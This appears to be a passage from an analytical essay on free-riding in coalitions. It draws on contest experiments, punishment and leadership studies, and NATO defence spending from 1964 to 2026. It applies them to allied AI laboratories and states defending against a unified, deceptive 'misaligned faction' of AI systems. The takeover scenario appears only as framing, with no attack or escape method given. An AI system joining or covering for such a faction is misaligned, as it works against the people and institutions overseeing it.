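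Even without punishment, teams spent 1,035 points a round on average, while single players spent 498. Spending fell over time, so the last five rounds are a better guide to what experienced players do. In those rounds, teams facing a single player spent 612 points and their opponents spent 347. Spending at those levels gives the team a 64% chance of winning, compared with the predicted 50%.

The teams' lead over their opponents is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). With only 11 pairings, however, the single players' 347 is not statistically distinguishable from 250. In the last five rounds, teams facing other teams spent 642 and single players facing each other spent 448. This gap was statistically significant over the whole experiment but not in those last rounds.

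### Between selfish and united

Economists describe the teams' 612 points as overspending because it is almost two and a half times what selfish players are predicted to spend, but it was less than would have been best for each team's joint interest.

A single decision-maker in charge of all four members would have 4,000 points at stake. In equilibrium, this united team would spend 640 and its opponent 160. The real teams spent close to 640, but their opponents spent more than twice the equilibrium amount. A united team would have responded by spending more.

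Solving the lottery model's equilibrium condition for a side's own effort, X, gives its best reply when its stake is V and its opponent spends Y:

X = √(V · Y) − Y

If the opponent spends 347, a selfish member with a stake of 1,000 wants the team to spend 242 in total, while a united team with a stake of 4,000 would spend 831. The table compares these new calculations with what the teams did. The last column is the team's expected winnings minus its spending.

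| Team | Its spending | Opponent's spending | Its chance of winning | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish members, best reply | 242 | 347 | 41% | 1,402 |
| Actual teams, last five rounds | 612 | 347 | 64% | 1,941 |
| United team, best reply | 831 | 347 | 71% | 1,991 |
| United team, in equilibrium | 640 | 160 | 80% | 2,560 |

The teams' spending was a little over 60% of the way from the selfish level to the united level. Free-riding still lowered their chance of winning by about 7 percentage points. It reduced their earnings by very few points, because the extra tokens would have used up most of what they stood to gain. A coalition fighting for survival would care more about the lower chance of winning.

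### A few members carried the team

In the Nottingham experiment, contributions within teams facing a single player became more unequal over time. The lowest contributor gave just under a third of what the highest gave in the first five rounds, but only 9% in the last five.

Players who gave the most in the first five rounds tended to remain the top contributors, and by the end they were still giving about 2.3 times as much as those who had given the least. Abbink and colleagues compare them to activists who never seem to tire. On average, a team's top contributor spent about as much as the single opponent, so the team's advantage came from the other three members' contributions.

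Team members also differed in whose contributions they responded to. The top contributors gave more after a round in which the next most generous member had given a lot. The others responded more to the least generous member, giving less when that member gave less. One conspicuous free-rider might therefore discourage a coalition's middling contributors while its strongest member keeps contributing.

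Everyone in these teams had the same amount to gain, but Sheremeta also reviews contests in which one member of each team valued the prize more than the others. That member spent more, the others were more likely to free-ride, and the member with the most to gain sometimes ended up with less than its team-mates. This exploitation of the great by the small almost disappeared when only the lowest effort in the team counted, as the weakest-link models predict. All of these experiments used linear costs, so they cannot show whether costs that rise more and more steeply with effort spread the work more evenly, as they should in theory.

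### Larger groups kept winning

Researchers have tested the group-size paradox by having groups of different sizes compete. In 1989 the psychologists Amnon Rapoport and Gary Bornstein set three people against five. Each person could contribute a fixed amount or nothing. According to Sheremeta, the larger group contributed less per person but still won more often.

Kugler and colleagues also matched three against five in *Public good provision in inter-team conflicts* (2010), but let members choose how much to give. When the winners divided the prize equally, the theory predicted that each member of the smaller group would give 7.8 and each member of the larger group 2.8. The smaller group would give about 23 in total, against the larger group's 14, and win 63% of the time. When the winners divided the prize in proportion to effort, the theory predicted that everyone would give 32.8 and the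 larger group would win 63% of the time. In the experiment, the larger group was more likely to win under both rules, and members of groups that divided the prize equally gave more than predicted.

Three other studies had similar results. Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2011), like Abbink and colleagues, compared one-against-four contests with four-against-four contests and found that larger groups spent more in total. Ke (2013) found that pairs spent more than individuals. In Levine and Palfrey's laboratory elections (2007), people were less likely to vote when their group was larger, but larger groups still tended to win.

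Sheremeta concluded that larger groups were more likely to win in every existing experiment on the question, even where the theory predicted the opposite. Olson was therefore right that people do less in larger groups, but wrong, at least in these experiments, that the groups do worse as a result. Most of the groups had five members or fewer, so they were smaller than a group of nine laboratories and states and much smaller than Olson's millions of farmers.

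Larger groups in these contests had advantages besides their numbers. In the Nottingham experiment, a group of four had four times as many points to spend as its single opponent. Each member of a winning group received the full prize, so the group also had four times as much to gain in total.

### Groups that decide as one

Bornstein distinguished unitary groups, whose members decide jointly, from non-cooperative groups, whose members decide individually. The teams in Nottingham were non-cooperative. A coalition of laboratories and states would also be non-cooperative, unless its members gave control of their defence to a common authority. A misaligned faction with one shared goal would behave more like a unitary group or a single player.

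An experiment with groups that act as a single player suggests that numbers alone are not much of an advantage. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, recruited 368 students at Wuhan University in China. In one version, a pair of players faced a single player for a prize of 400 points. The pair agreed by chat on a joint effort and split the cost and any winnings equally, so neither member could free-ride. The pair as a whole had no more to gain than its opponent.

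The pairs won 50.36% of their contests against single players. The theory predicts this near-even split when both sides have the same total stake and neither suffers from free-riding, so the result is not an example of the group-size paradox. It suggests that the larger teams in other experiments won because their members brought extra money or stakes.

Many pairs expected to do better than they did. Before each contest, players chose between fighting and taking a safe payment slightly larger than what they could expect to earn by fighting, even if everyone played as the theory predicts. Members of pairs facing a single player chose to fight 71% of the time, compared with 42% for the single players. A substantial share of pair members thought their chance of winning was above 50%. A coalition might likewise overestimate its strength because of its size, especially if it counts resources its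 members have not committed.

Partners usually agreed easily. They entered different amounts and had to try again in only 38 of 692 chats. When pairs faced other pairs, though, players whose earlier discussions had taken longer were less willing to fight. Nine governments and companies with different information and legal duties would presumably find it much harder to agree on an amount than two students with a minute to talk.

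In *Social dilemmas between individuals and groups* (2013), Kugler and Bornstein studied single players and non-cooperative groups over 120 rounds. Sheremeta cites this study for the observation that single players are usually more likely to beat groups, which is the opposite of the Nottingham result. The two experiments are hard to compare because Kugler and Bornstein used standard social-dilemma games, in which each member's interest conflicts with the group's.

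The number of rounds may also matter. In Nottingham, teams facing a single player cut their spending by 272 points between rounds 11–15 and rounds 16–20, while their opponents' spending hardly changed. There was no clear trend within the last five rounds, so the decline may have ended. But 20 rounds are too few to show whether a team can keep up its effort for years.

### Allies who expect to fight each other

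The members of these teams had no reason to fear one another, but Ke, Konrad and Morath's *Brothers in arms* tested allies who might have to fight each other for the prize after winning it. Their model predicts that such allies will hold back against the common opponent.

The participants free-rode much less than selfish players would, even though they had no direct contact, could not communicate and did not keep the same partner. The prospect of a later fight did not stop them from spending heavily against the common opponent. But once they had beaten that opponent, their solidarity could fade quickly or vanish.

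This is mildly encouraging for competing laboratories, since it suggests that rivalry need not ruin the common defence, but it is less encouraging about what happens afterwards. The participants also could not start the second fight early, whereas a laboratory can work against its competitors while the common danger lasts.

### Why people spend more than predicted

Whether allies outside the laboratory would be equally generous depends on why the participants spent so much. They may simply have enjoyed winning. People spend too much even when nobody has a team. Sheremeta found a median excess of 72% across 30 experiments with individual contestants.

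The pleasure of winning would not have to be large. In the Nottingham contests between single players, players spent an average of 448 points, which is what selfish players would spend if winning were worth 1,792 points instead of 1,000. At the experiment's exchange rate of 30 points to a penny, the prize was worth 33p and the pleasure of winning it would be worth another 26p.

The same pleasure in winning cannot explain why teams spent more. For teams facing each other to spend 642 points, at least one member of each would have to value winning at 2,568 points. Loyalty to team-mates could explain the difference if the most committed member felt the usual pleasure in winning and also valued each team-mate's prize about a quarter as much as their own.

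Some researchers think that loyalty to a group comes with hostility to outsiders. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) suggest that this combination, known as parochial altruism, may explain why people cooperate so readily within their group and fight so wastefully against others. Sheremeta's review describes the evidence as mixed, since most studies find that people are generous to their own side but fewer find that they want to hurt the other.

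The Wuhan experiment also supports generosity more than hostility as an explanation. Average spending per person was between 75 and 83 points in every version, for both single players and pairs, compared with a prediction of 50. If being in a group made people much more aggressive, the pairs should have overspent by much more than the single players. The difference may have been so small because partners shared all costs, which left no free-riding for generosity to overcome. Pairs of students who have just met may also feel less hostility than larger or older groups.

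Rivalry between groups can increase cooperation even when winning earns nothing. In *Unity Through Rivalry*, players' groups competed in a tournament that did not affect the players' earnings. Cooperation rose by about 42% in first rounds and about 15% over all rounds. Fewer players refused to cooperate from the start, and more cooperated until their partner failed to.

Simple mistakes could also make teams look more generous than they are. Someone whose best choice is to give almost nothing can make a large mistake only by giving too much. Suppose everyone in the four-against-one contest picked a number between 0 and 1,000 at random in one round out of five, and otherwise contributed an equal share of their side's predicted 250. Teams would spend 600 on average and single players 300, which is close to the 612 and 347 that Abbink and colleagues observed.

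The fall in spending over the first ten rounds also suggests that people were learning. But random mistakes would not keep the same members as their teams' top spenders from beginning to end, so some people must have been persistently generous, competitive or confused. No single motive is likely to explain all of the overspending, because people in group conflicts often want different things, as Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta (2025) point out in *In‐Group Versus Out‐Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict*.

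### From students to states and firms

The participants in Nottingham earned an average of £7.83 for about 45 minutes. With 33p at stake in each round, it cost them very little to enjoy the contest or be loyal to a stranger. Pleasure in winning that is worth 26p to a player will not grow to match a defence budget of several billion dollars. If that pleasure explains most of the extra spending, laboratories and states should behave more like the selfish players in the models. Loyalty might carry over better, because its value rises with what the other members stand to lose. A government may care deeply about the survival of an ally's population, but a company's board has less reason to care about a competitor.

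In 1993, Erev and colleagues studied physical work instead of token purchases, paying people to pick fruit in an orange grove under different schemes. Sheremeta reports that output was 35% higher when groups competed for a bonus. Output also tended to rise over time with competition, but it fell when pickers were paid individually or shared their group's earnings without competing.

Fixed teams probably also reduced free-riding. The Nottingham participants saw exactly what each team-mate had given and knew they would play together again in the next round. Laboratories and states also deal with one another repeatedly, but they often cannot see what others spend on security or tell whether the money is well spent. *Brothers in arms* found little free-riding even without repeated play, so fixed teams cannot be the whole explanation.

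The way participants got their money is a more serious difference. Each received 1,000 new points every round and could only spend them on fighting or keep them as cash. An AI laboratory that spends on defence gives up research and products, and a competitor that spends less may overtake it. Every new member of a Nottingham team also brought another 1,000 points, whereas the nine allies in the AI case divide a fixed stock of resources. Comparing a team of four with a single player does not show the effect of dividing a fixed stock.

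Differences in wealth seem to affect how hard people fight, although in the lottery model they matter only when one side runs out of money. *‘Doggedness’ or ‘disengagement’?* (2015) studied contributions in competing teams with unequal resources. According to Sheremeta, members of the stronger teams put in more effort. A majority that owns most of the world's computing power might therefore use more of its advantage than the model implies.

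A misaligned faction might also be a more capable opponent than a student. In the models, a unified adversary takes advantage of a weak coalition, but single players in Nottingham did not clearly adjust to changes in a team's spending from one round to the next. They also spent more than was in their own interest. Against a team that spends 612, the best reply for someone with 1,000 points at stake is about 170, which would leave the team with a 78% chance of winning. If the opponent had 4,000 points at stake, as much as the whole team, and could borrow or save what it needed, its best reply would be about 953. The team's chance would then fall to 39%, even if its members contributed as much as those in the experiment.

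## Experiments on what makes members contribute, with people and with AI agents

Researchers have tried to raise contributions in laboratory contests by letting members punish one another, talk, follow a leader or earn a reward that depends on effort. Most of these remedies work, though they sometimes leave the group poorer.

### Punishing low contributors

Abbink and colleagues added punishment to their contest between two teams of four. After each round, members could assign one another deduction tokens, each of which cost the giver one point and took three from the receiver. Selfish players would never use them, because punishing in the last round costs money and cannot change anyone's later behaviour. Everyone can foresee this, so a threat to punish in the round before would not be credible, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

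Participants punished one another throughout the experiment. The members who gave most did most of the punishing, and they targeted those who gave furthest below the team's average. The table shows averages for the last five rounds. The last row is a new calculation, based on each team winning half the time on average.

| Per team and round | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the contest | 642 | 1,530 |
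| Points lost through punishment | 0 | about 640 |
| Lowest contribution as a share of the highest | 12% | 52% |
| Expected winnings minus all costs | 1,358 | about −170 |

A single decision-maker in charge of a whole team would have spent 1,000 points against an equally united rival. Teams spent less than this without punishment and 50% more than this with it. The extra effort on the two sides cancelled out. Including the cost of punishment, teams with punishment lost 869% of what selfish players would lose, compared with 257% for teams without punishment.

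Much of this waste arose because both teams could punish. The experiment did not test punishment in a team facing a single player. If such a team also spent 1,530 points while its opponent went on spending 347, it would win 82% of the time instead of 64%. After subtracting what it spent on the contest and on punishment, it would have about 1,090 points left instead of 1,940. A coalition fighting for survival might accept that loss. A selfish opponent with only 1,000 points at stake would do best to give up.

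The gains from punishment can also cover its cost if contributions are useful apart from the contest. The economist Lauri Sääksvuori and two colleagues ran such an experiment, which the Max Planck Society described in *Selfless behaviour brings success for all* (2011). Over 30 rounds, players put money into a group account, and the researchers doubled it and divided it among the members. Some groups also competed to have the most money in their account. Members of competing groups promptly paid to punish selfish team-mates instead of waiting for somebody else to do it. Sheremeta reports that groups that could punish did better than those that could not.

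In Nottingham, contributions only improved the chance of winning, but some defences against a misaligned faction would be useful for other reasons too. For example, a laboratory that repairs software all the allies use also protects them from ordinary criminals. Pressure to contribute to such work is less likely to be wasteful.

People sometimes punish members who cooperate. In the experiments of *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, cooperators spent more than defectors on punishing defectors, but both types of member spent equal amounts on punishing cooperators. Competition between groups did not significantly change how much people spent on punishing cooperators.

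Laboratories belong to countries as well as to any wider coalition, so allies might hesitate to punish across borders or might punish only foreigners. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* studied local groups inside a larger one. Members could keep their points, give them to the local group or give them to everyone. Punishment increased cooperation, and members punished their own group and other groups to a similar extent. However, groups formed for an experiment lack the loyalties and secrets of states, and a state may protect its own companies from foreign penalties.

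### Defending is easier than attacking

In the Nottingham contest, both sides wanted the same prize, but allies facing a misaligned faction mainly want to keep what they have. In *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, De Dreu, Gross and colleagues designed a game for such cases and ran it with 276 people in 46 contests, each between three attackers and three defenders.

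Everyone received 20 units a round and could give any number of them to their side. The units they gave were lost whatever happened. If the attackers gave more in total than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had kept. Otherwise, everyone kept what they had left.

Defenders gave about 10.6 units each and attackers about 7.7. Defenders' contributions also varied less, and few defenders gave nothing. The attackers won 22.5% of the time, less than the 32% predicted for selfish players.

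De Dreu and colleagues then tested two ways to help the groups organize. When members could punish one another, the share of attackers who gave nothing fell from 23% to 13%, but attackers won no more often. When members decided one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, the attackers' success rate rose from 20% to 35%. Neither change significantly affected how much defenders gave.

The attackers' main difficulty seems to have been coordinating when to attack. A weak attack wastes whatever its members contribute, so an attacker wants to contribute a lot only when the others do too. When members decide in turn, later ones can see whether the first has committed. Defenders have less need for such signals, because they can lose everything in any round.

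People defend more readily than they attack, which is encouraging for a coalition. But the defenders in these games also benefited from their opponents' confusion, which a faction under one command would not have. De Dreu and colleagues calculate that attackers would win 37.5% of the time if each side acted as a single player. They did not test a united attacker against separate defenders, which is the case closest to a divided coalition facing a unified adversary.

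Even a low success rate is dangerous if attacks continue. If attackers win 22.5% of the time, defenders have only a 28% chance of surviving five independent attacks. At a success rate of 35%, the chance is 12%. The participants received 20 new units after every round, even when they lost, whereas a real coalition that loses might not get another chance.

### Talking to allies and to the enemy

Communication costs less than punishment and also makes groups fight harder. *Communication in intergroup conflicts* (Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori, 2012) found that groups spent significantly more when members could talk only among themselves than when nobody could talk. *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2012) found that talking within a group led to better coordination and fiercer competition when only the lowest effort in each group counted.

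In *Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?*, Mäs and Dijkstra (2014) found that conversation between group members fuelled conflict even though there was no sign that participants wanted to harm their opponents. They also tested whether people contributed to avoid the guilt of letting others down, but their analysis did not support that explanation.

Sheremeta describes an experiment in which groups consistently chose to communicate even though it lowered their earnings.

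Talking to the opposing group has the reverse effect. When Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori let all participants talk to each other, across both groups, the groups spent less than they did without communication and avoided conflict by taking turns to win. Competing laboratories could also take turns in some of their own disputes, which would leave more resources for the common defence, but they could not do this with a faction whose first victory would be permanent.

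### Leaders who set an example, advise or reward

Leaders can influence a group without making its decisions. In *Let's (Not) Escalate This!* (Heine and Riedl, 2025), 360 people in groups of four competed against other groups of four for 15 rounds. In some groups, a randomly chosen leader contributed first, and the others saw the amount before choosing their own contributions.

If everyone were selfish, the leader would give nothing and the followers would make up the difference. In the experiment, followers instead tended to give more when their leader gave more. However, leading by example did not raise a group's total spending by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.14). The groups without leaders already spent far more than predicted, which left less free-riding for a leader to correct.

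Other leaders also received the whole prize of 1,920 tokens after a win and could divide it as they liked. A selfish leader would keep it all, and the followers, expecting this, would contribute nothing. Most leaders in the experiment were more generous. About 60% of the payments to followers were close to an equal share, though followers who had given far less than their leader received almost nothing. These groups spent somewhat more than groups without leaders, but the evidence for the difference is weak (p = 0.095).

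These leaders rewarded effort quite strongly. After a win, each extra token a follower had given relative to the leader was associated with about 1.8 more tokens of prize money. If the group won half the time, the follower would therefore get back nearly all of each extra token, about 0.9 on average.

Heine and Riedl also let the leaders of opposing groups chat privately before each round. When leaders could only set an example, groups whose leaders could chat spent less than groups whose leaders could not, and their spending fell over time. When leaders controlled the prize, chatting made no significant difference. Talk that brings peace between two human groups might only weaken a coalition's defence against a deceptive faction, so a coalition should be careful about private contact between its leader and an opponent.

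A leader who can only give advice still has some influence. In *The Impact of Management Incentives in Intergroup Contests* (Eisenkopf, 2013), 296 students competed in groups of two. Most groups had a manager who sent both members a message, chatted with each separately and then recommended how much to contribute. The managers could not contribute themselves, and they could not reward or punish anyone.

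Groups spent most when their manager earned more from high spending, and least when the manager earned more from low spending. Members followed the recommendation most closely when the manager received a fixed fee. Heine and Riedl interpret the study as showing no strong effect of the managers' incentives, so these differences may not have mattered much. Still, a coalition would have a reason to take advice on security spending from someone who neither sells security products nor works for one of the competing laboratories.

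### Matching the remedy to the task

A group can also promise in advance to reward effort, without relying on a leader's discretion. Sheremeta reviews three experiments that compared splitting a prize equally with splitting it in proportion to effort. People put in more effort when their share depended on it, as theory predicts. In another experiment, Sutter (2006) found that members worked harder when they would bargain over the prize than when they would split it equally.

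The best remedy also depends on how members' efforts combine. In Sheremeta's 2011 experiment, groups made the most effort when contributions were added together, although some members free-rode. When only the lowest contribution counted, almost nobody free-rode and members learned to contribute at a common level.

Members who all contribute the same amount can still contribute too little, because nobody gains by being the only one to contribute more. In the weakest-link experiments that Sheremeta reviews, most groups cooperated at a very high level once members could talk. Laboratories that share a network might therefore agree on a high security standard fairly easily if all of them can afford it. A joint search for rogue systems is more likely to need payment or penalties.

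Payment and punishment both require members to see what each member has done. This is harder for laboratories than for the participants in Nottingham, because the evidence a laboratory's allies would need may contain commercial or military secrets.

### When AI agents decide how much to give

Laboratories may leave some of these choices to AI agents that allocate computing time or respond to intrusions. The experiments above tested only people, and some of the remedies depended on how people feel about one another. Participants paid to punish free-riders when a selfish player would not have, and they followed generous leaders whom they could have exploited. An AI agent might imitate this behaviour, because language models learn from human writing, or it might do only what its instructions require.

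If agents follow instructions closely, their contributions depend on what their owners tell them to value. In the earlier example, nine allies with stakes of 100 each face a faction whose stake is also 100, and costs are linear. If every agent counts only its owner's stake and they share the effort equally, each owner's expected payoff after costs is about 47. If every agent instead counts all nine stakes, they spend 81 in total and win 90% of the time, and each owner's expected payoff rises to 81.

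Each owner would still prefer to give selfish instructions. If one owner does so while the other eight agents still count all nine stakes, those eight supply the whole 81 and the selfish owner can expect 90. If only one agent counts all nine stakes, it supplies all 81 and its owner is left with 9. Delegating the decision to agents therefore does not remove the free-rider problem, because owners can free-ride through their instructions.

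AI agents could make some remedies more reliable. An owner could instruct an agent in advance to cut off any ally that contributes less than an agreed standard, even if doing so also hurts the owner, where a human manager might relent. Allies could also inspect the instructions given to one another's agents and agree to match contributions. They would need some way to check that the agent in use is the one they inspected, and that it follows its instructions under pressure.

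Penalties might also work differently on AI agents than on people. A fine takes money from the agent's owner, so it will change the agent's behaviour only if its training or instructions lead it to protect that money. Otherwise, the fine works only if the owner responds by changing the instructions.

Having language models play the Nottingham game would answer only some of these questions. A model loses nothing of value by giving up points in a game, whereas a laboratory that moves chips to defence delays its own products. The models' training data probably include descriptions of similar experiments, so they may reproduce the textbook solution or the usual human result. Four copies of one model are likely to reason in similar ways, which makes them poor stand-ins for four independent allies, and they might resemble the unified adversary more than the coalition. A contribution rate measured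 in one model may not hold for the model that replaces it a few months later.

A better test would use agents from several developers, working for different owners who each have a real computing budget and a job to finish. The agents could spend part of their budgets on a shared defence against an attacker that responds to what they do. Owners should also be able to rewrite their agents' instructions between rounds, since an owner who sees the others contributing may tell its own agent to stop contributing.

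## Defence spending in NATO from 1964 to 2026

A government that pays for a common defence has less money for schools, roads or tax cuts, a greater sacrifice than losing a few points in an experiment. NATO has published its members' defence spending under a common definition since 1963. Economists have used such figures to test whether allies free-ride as the theory predicts.

### The 1964 test

Olson and Zeckhauser used 1964 figures to rank 14 NATO members by the size of their economies and by the share of national income they spent on defence. The United States had the largest economy and spent the highest share, 9.0%, while Luxembourg had the smallest and spent the lowest, 1.7%. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.49, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the lists are unrelated. A correlation that high would arise by chance less than one time in 20. The correlation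 for 1960 was 0.64.

Larger members often had higher incomes per person, but this does not appear to explain the result, because members with higher incomes spent, if anything, a slightly smaller share on defence.

Portugal fits the theory worst. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, more than any ally except the United States, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. A new calculation from the same data gives a correlation of 0.73 without Portugal and 0.65 without both Portugal and the United States. If only the United States is excluded, the correlation is 0.36, which is too low to rule out chance. So the pattern among members other than the United States is fairly strong, but only without Portugal. Portugal's colonial war is a good reason to exclude it, though dropping a case because it doesn't fit is always risky.

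The imbalance was large in money terms. The United States had 60% of the members' combined income and did 71% of their defence spending.

### Why the pattern faded

Later studies did not find the same pattern. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, reviewed earlier results and added their own. Between 1950 and 1966, larger members reliably spent a larger share of their income on defence, but from 1967 the link was no longer statistically significant, except in 1973, during the Vietnam War. Sandler and Murdoch found no significant link in any year from 1988 to 1999, even after allowing for income per person and the length of each country's exposed borders.

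Olson and Zeckhauser's basic model treats defence as one product that protects every ally. Other economists, including Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou in 1967 and Sandler in 1977, suggested a joint-product model, in which defence spending produces several benefits at once and only some of them reach the other allies.

Nuclear missiles are the purest case of a shared benefit, because a believable threat to retaliate can protect 18 countries as well as 15. Troops are harder to share, because an army that guards a longer border is thinner at every point and its government can decide whose border it guards. Some spending helps only the country that pays. Britain's forces in the Falkland Islands, 12,000 kilometres away, served British interests, and Greece and Turkey built up forces in Cyprus against each other.

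The more an ally depends on its own forces for protection, the less it can free-ride. In the earlier example, two nations with incomes of 100 and 95 billion dollars could each rely fully on the other's forces, and they spent 7.6 and 2.6 billion on defence. If only half of each nation's spending protected its ally, they would spend 7.2 and 6.3 billion. Most of the imbalance would disappear, although both would still free-ride to some extent.

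NATO changed its strategy at about the time the pattern faded. Until 1966 the alliance relied on an American threat to answer any Soviet advance with nuclear weapons. In 1967 it adopted flexible response, a plan to meet an attack with conventional forces first and escalate only if necessary. An ally that neglected its army might then attract an attack, so even small members had a reason to spend on defence.

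Oneal (1990), in *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO*, offers a different explanation. He argues that NATO's defence remained close to a pure public good, but that Greece, Turkey and Portugal increasingly spent money on their own aims while the other European members learned to cooperate. If he is right, the theory still describes the alliance, and the correlation was a poor test of it.

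The timing favours the joint-product model, but the 1964 data give Oneal some support. Portugal alone lowered the correlation from 0.73 to 0.49, and three such countries could easily hide a real pattern among the rest.

Sandler and Murdoch also compared what each ally paid with what it had to protect. As a rough measure of benefit, they averaged its shares of the alliance's income, population and exposed borders. In 1990 France accounted for 8.5% of the spending and received 6.4% of the benefits, while the Netherlands had about 1.5% of each. They found no systematic gap between allies' shares of spending and benefits in any year of the 1990s. Earlier work had found the same for every fifth year from 1965 to 1990 except 1985, during Ronald Reagan's military build-up.

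Sandler and Murdoch took this match as a sign that underinvestment was limited, which seems too generous. With only 15 members in most years, their test would detect only large gaps, and they weighted the three benefits equally because nobody knows what weights governments use. Allies could also pay exactly in proportion to their benefits and still spend half of what they would choose together.

### Spending after Crimea and the invasion of Ukraine

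NATO defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. National leaders repeated the pledge in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Three members spent at least 2% in 2014 and seven did in 2022, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.

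Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had a much larger effect. In the eight years before it, European members and Canada raised their spending by 33% after inflation, or nearly 4% a year. In the three years after it, they raised it by 54%, or about 15% a year.

At The Hague in 2025, the members set a new target of spending 5% of GDP by 2035. Of this, 3.5% is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and 1.5% is for related purposes, such as protecting power grids and computer networks. Spain negotiated an exemption. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), five members should reach the 3.5% target in 2026 and 17 the 1.5% target.

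The American share of NATO defence spending was 70% in 2021, almost the same as in 1964, but has since fallen to 57%. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, reports NATO's latest estimates in 2021 prices. European members and Canada will spend about 634 billion dollars in 2026, or 2.53% of their combined GDP, and the United States about 850 billion. The United States has roughly half of the members' combined income, so it still pays slightly more than its proportional share.

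In the basic theory, an ally cuts its own budget when the others spend more. That effect is hard to see from 2022 to 2025, when American spending rose by about 8% after inflation and the other members raised theirs much faster. But the threat grew at the same time, and the Europeans might have raised their budgets even more if the United States had spent less.

In *Free-riding in alliances*, Plümper and Neumayer (2015) object to tests like the 1964 one because large countries have wider military interests, and so would spend a larger share of their income even if nobody free-rode. They therefore study the growth of spending rather than its level. A small member's safety depends on both its largest ally's spending and the enemy's strength, so a fair test has to account for both. For a given threat, a free-rider would slow the growth of its own spending when its protector's spending grows faster.

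The evidence that small members free-ride is no stronger for other alliances. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances* summarizes a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. According to the study, earlier tests used badly specified models and their results may not apply beyond the cases they covered, which leaves little reliable evidence for the claim.

### The members nearest Russia

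The ranking by share of income is now very different from the 1964 ranking. The table combines Olson and Zeckhauser's figures with NATO's 2026 estimates, as reported by ICDS and by Lrytas in the Lithuanian news report *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026).

| Member | Share of national income spent on defence, 1964 | Share of GDP spent on defence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Not a member | 5.33% |
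| Estonia | Not a member | 5.11% |
| Latvia | Not a member | 4.92% |
| Poland | Not a member | 4.68% |
| Greece | 4.2% | 3.65% |
| United States | 9.0% | 3.17% |
| Norway | 3.9% | Over 3% |
| Denmark | 3.3% | Over 3% |
| Germany | 5.5% | 2.69% |
| United Kingdom | 7.0% | 2.56% |
| France | 6.7% | 2.2% |

Sweden also spends more than 3%. Of the nine members above that level, eight have smaller economies than Germany, the United Kingdom and France. The four that spend the most all border Russia. Euronews (2026) found that the highest spenders in 2025 were also concentrated on the eastern flank, although Poland ranked first that year.

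Sandler and Murdoch expected the burden to shift back to the largest allies as NATO took on peacekeeping and other tasks that benefit everyone. They also calculated that admitting the Baltic states would make the imbalance worse, assuming that new members would keep spending the same share of their income on defence. They were partly right about the United States, which still accounted for 70% of the spending in 2021, but the three Baltic states now spend a larger share of their income on defence than any other member.

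Countries near the border have more at stake, but that alone cannot explain these figures if those countries can rely fully on their allies' forces.

Suppose a country with an income of 100 billion dollars has allies that spend 1,400 billion on defence. As in the two-nation example, it counts the free protection it gets from them as part of its resources. If all of that spending protected it as well as its own would, its resources would total 1,500 billion. It would then spend 5 billion of its own on defence only if it wanted about 94% of the total to go to defence, which no government wants.

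If the country instead wants to spend a tenth of its resources on defence, it will spend 5 billion when it counts on only about 5.6 billion of its allies' spending. The example is crude, but it suggests that the Baltic governments regard most allied spending as a poor substitute for their own forces, perhaps because allied troops might arrive late or not at all. Their behaviour therefore fits the joint-product model better than the original theory.

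Proximity to Russia only partly explains how much members spend. Greece spends heavily because of its rivalry with Turkey, another member. Finland has a longer border with Russia than any other member but spends less than 3% of GDP. CEPA's *European NATO’s Warriors and Peaceniks* counts Germany, which does not border Russia, among the ten European members leading the increase, along with Poland and the Nordic and Baltic countries. An observer quoted there thinks high public debt holds some governments back. ICDS attributes the slow growth of defence spending in France, Italy and the United Kingdom mostly to financial obstacles.

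The members with the most at stake may spend the largest share of their income on defence, but those with the largest economies still supply most of the total. A few very willing small members therefore cannot make up for a reluctant large one. Between 2022 and 2025, Germany added over 40 billion dollars to its annual spending and Poland about 17 billion, although Poland devotes a much larger share of its income to defence.

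### What a spending share leaves out

A country's defence budget only loosely reflects what it does for its allies. The American figure includes forces in Asia, and every country's figure includes military pensions. Oneal reports that members have generally agreed to count all their forces, wherever they serve, on the grounds that deterrence elsewhere indirectly helps Europe. That argument may hold for some forces, but it hardly applies to pensions.

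NATO's spending figures also leave out other contributions. Conscripts' wages understate the value of their service, because the state forces them to serve for less than they could earn elsewhere. Oneal added 10% to the budgets of countries with conscription to allow for this, and a similar adjustment would raise Finland's figure. NATO's definition also excludes direct military aid to partner countries. A member that sends weapons to Ukraine may do more to weaken Russia than one that stores them at home, but the statistics would not show this.

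Lanoszka's broader objection, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, is that low European spending reflects a Cold War bargain in which the United States provided protection and its allies agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States benefited from that agreement, but the benefit does not appear in any budget. A country that spends little because of such a deal is not free-riding in the economists' sense, since it gives something in return.

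Researchers have tried to measure members' contributions by more than military spending. *An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding* combines parts of military spending with peacekeeping, global health spending and development aid, and tests how each member's contributions respond to those of its allies. Sandler and Murdoch had also built a broader measure for the 1990s and still found no sign that small members were free-riding on large ones.

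The basic figures are uncertain. Janes, a defence intelligence company, estimates that Latvia spends 5.4% of GDP in 2026, half a percentage point above NATO's estimate. It puts Montenegro below 1%, whereas NATO puts every member with armed forces except Slovenia at 2% or more. The choice of measure also matters. Norway has overtaken the United States in spending per person, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker*. A country's spending can also rise while its share of GDP falls, as happened in the United States in 2025, when SpaceWar reported a drop in the share from 3.30% to 3.19%.

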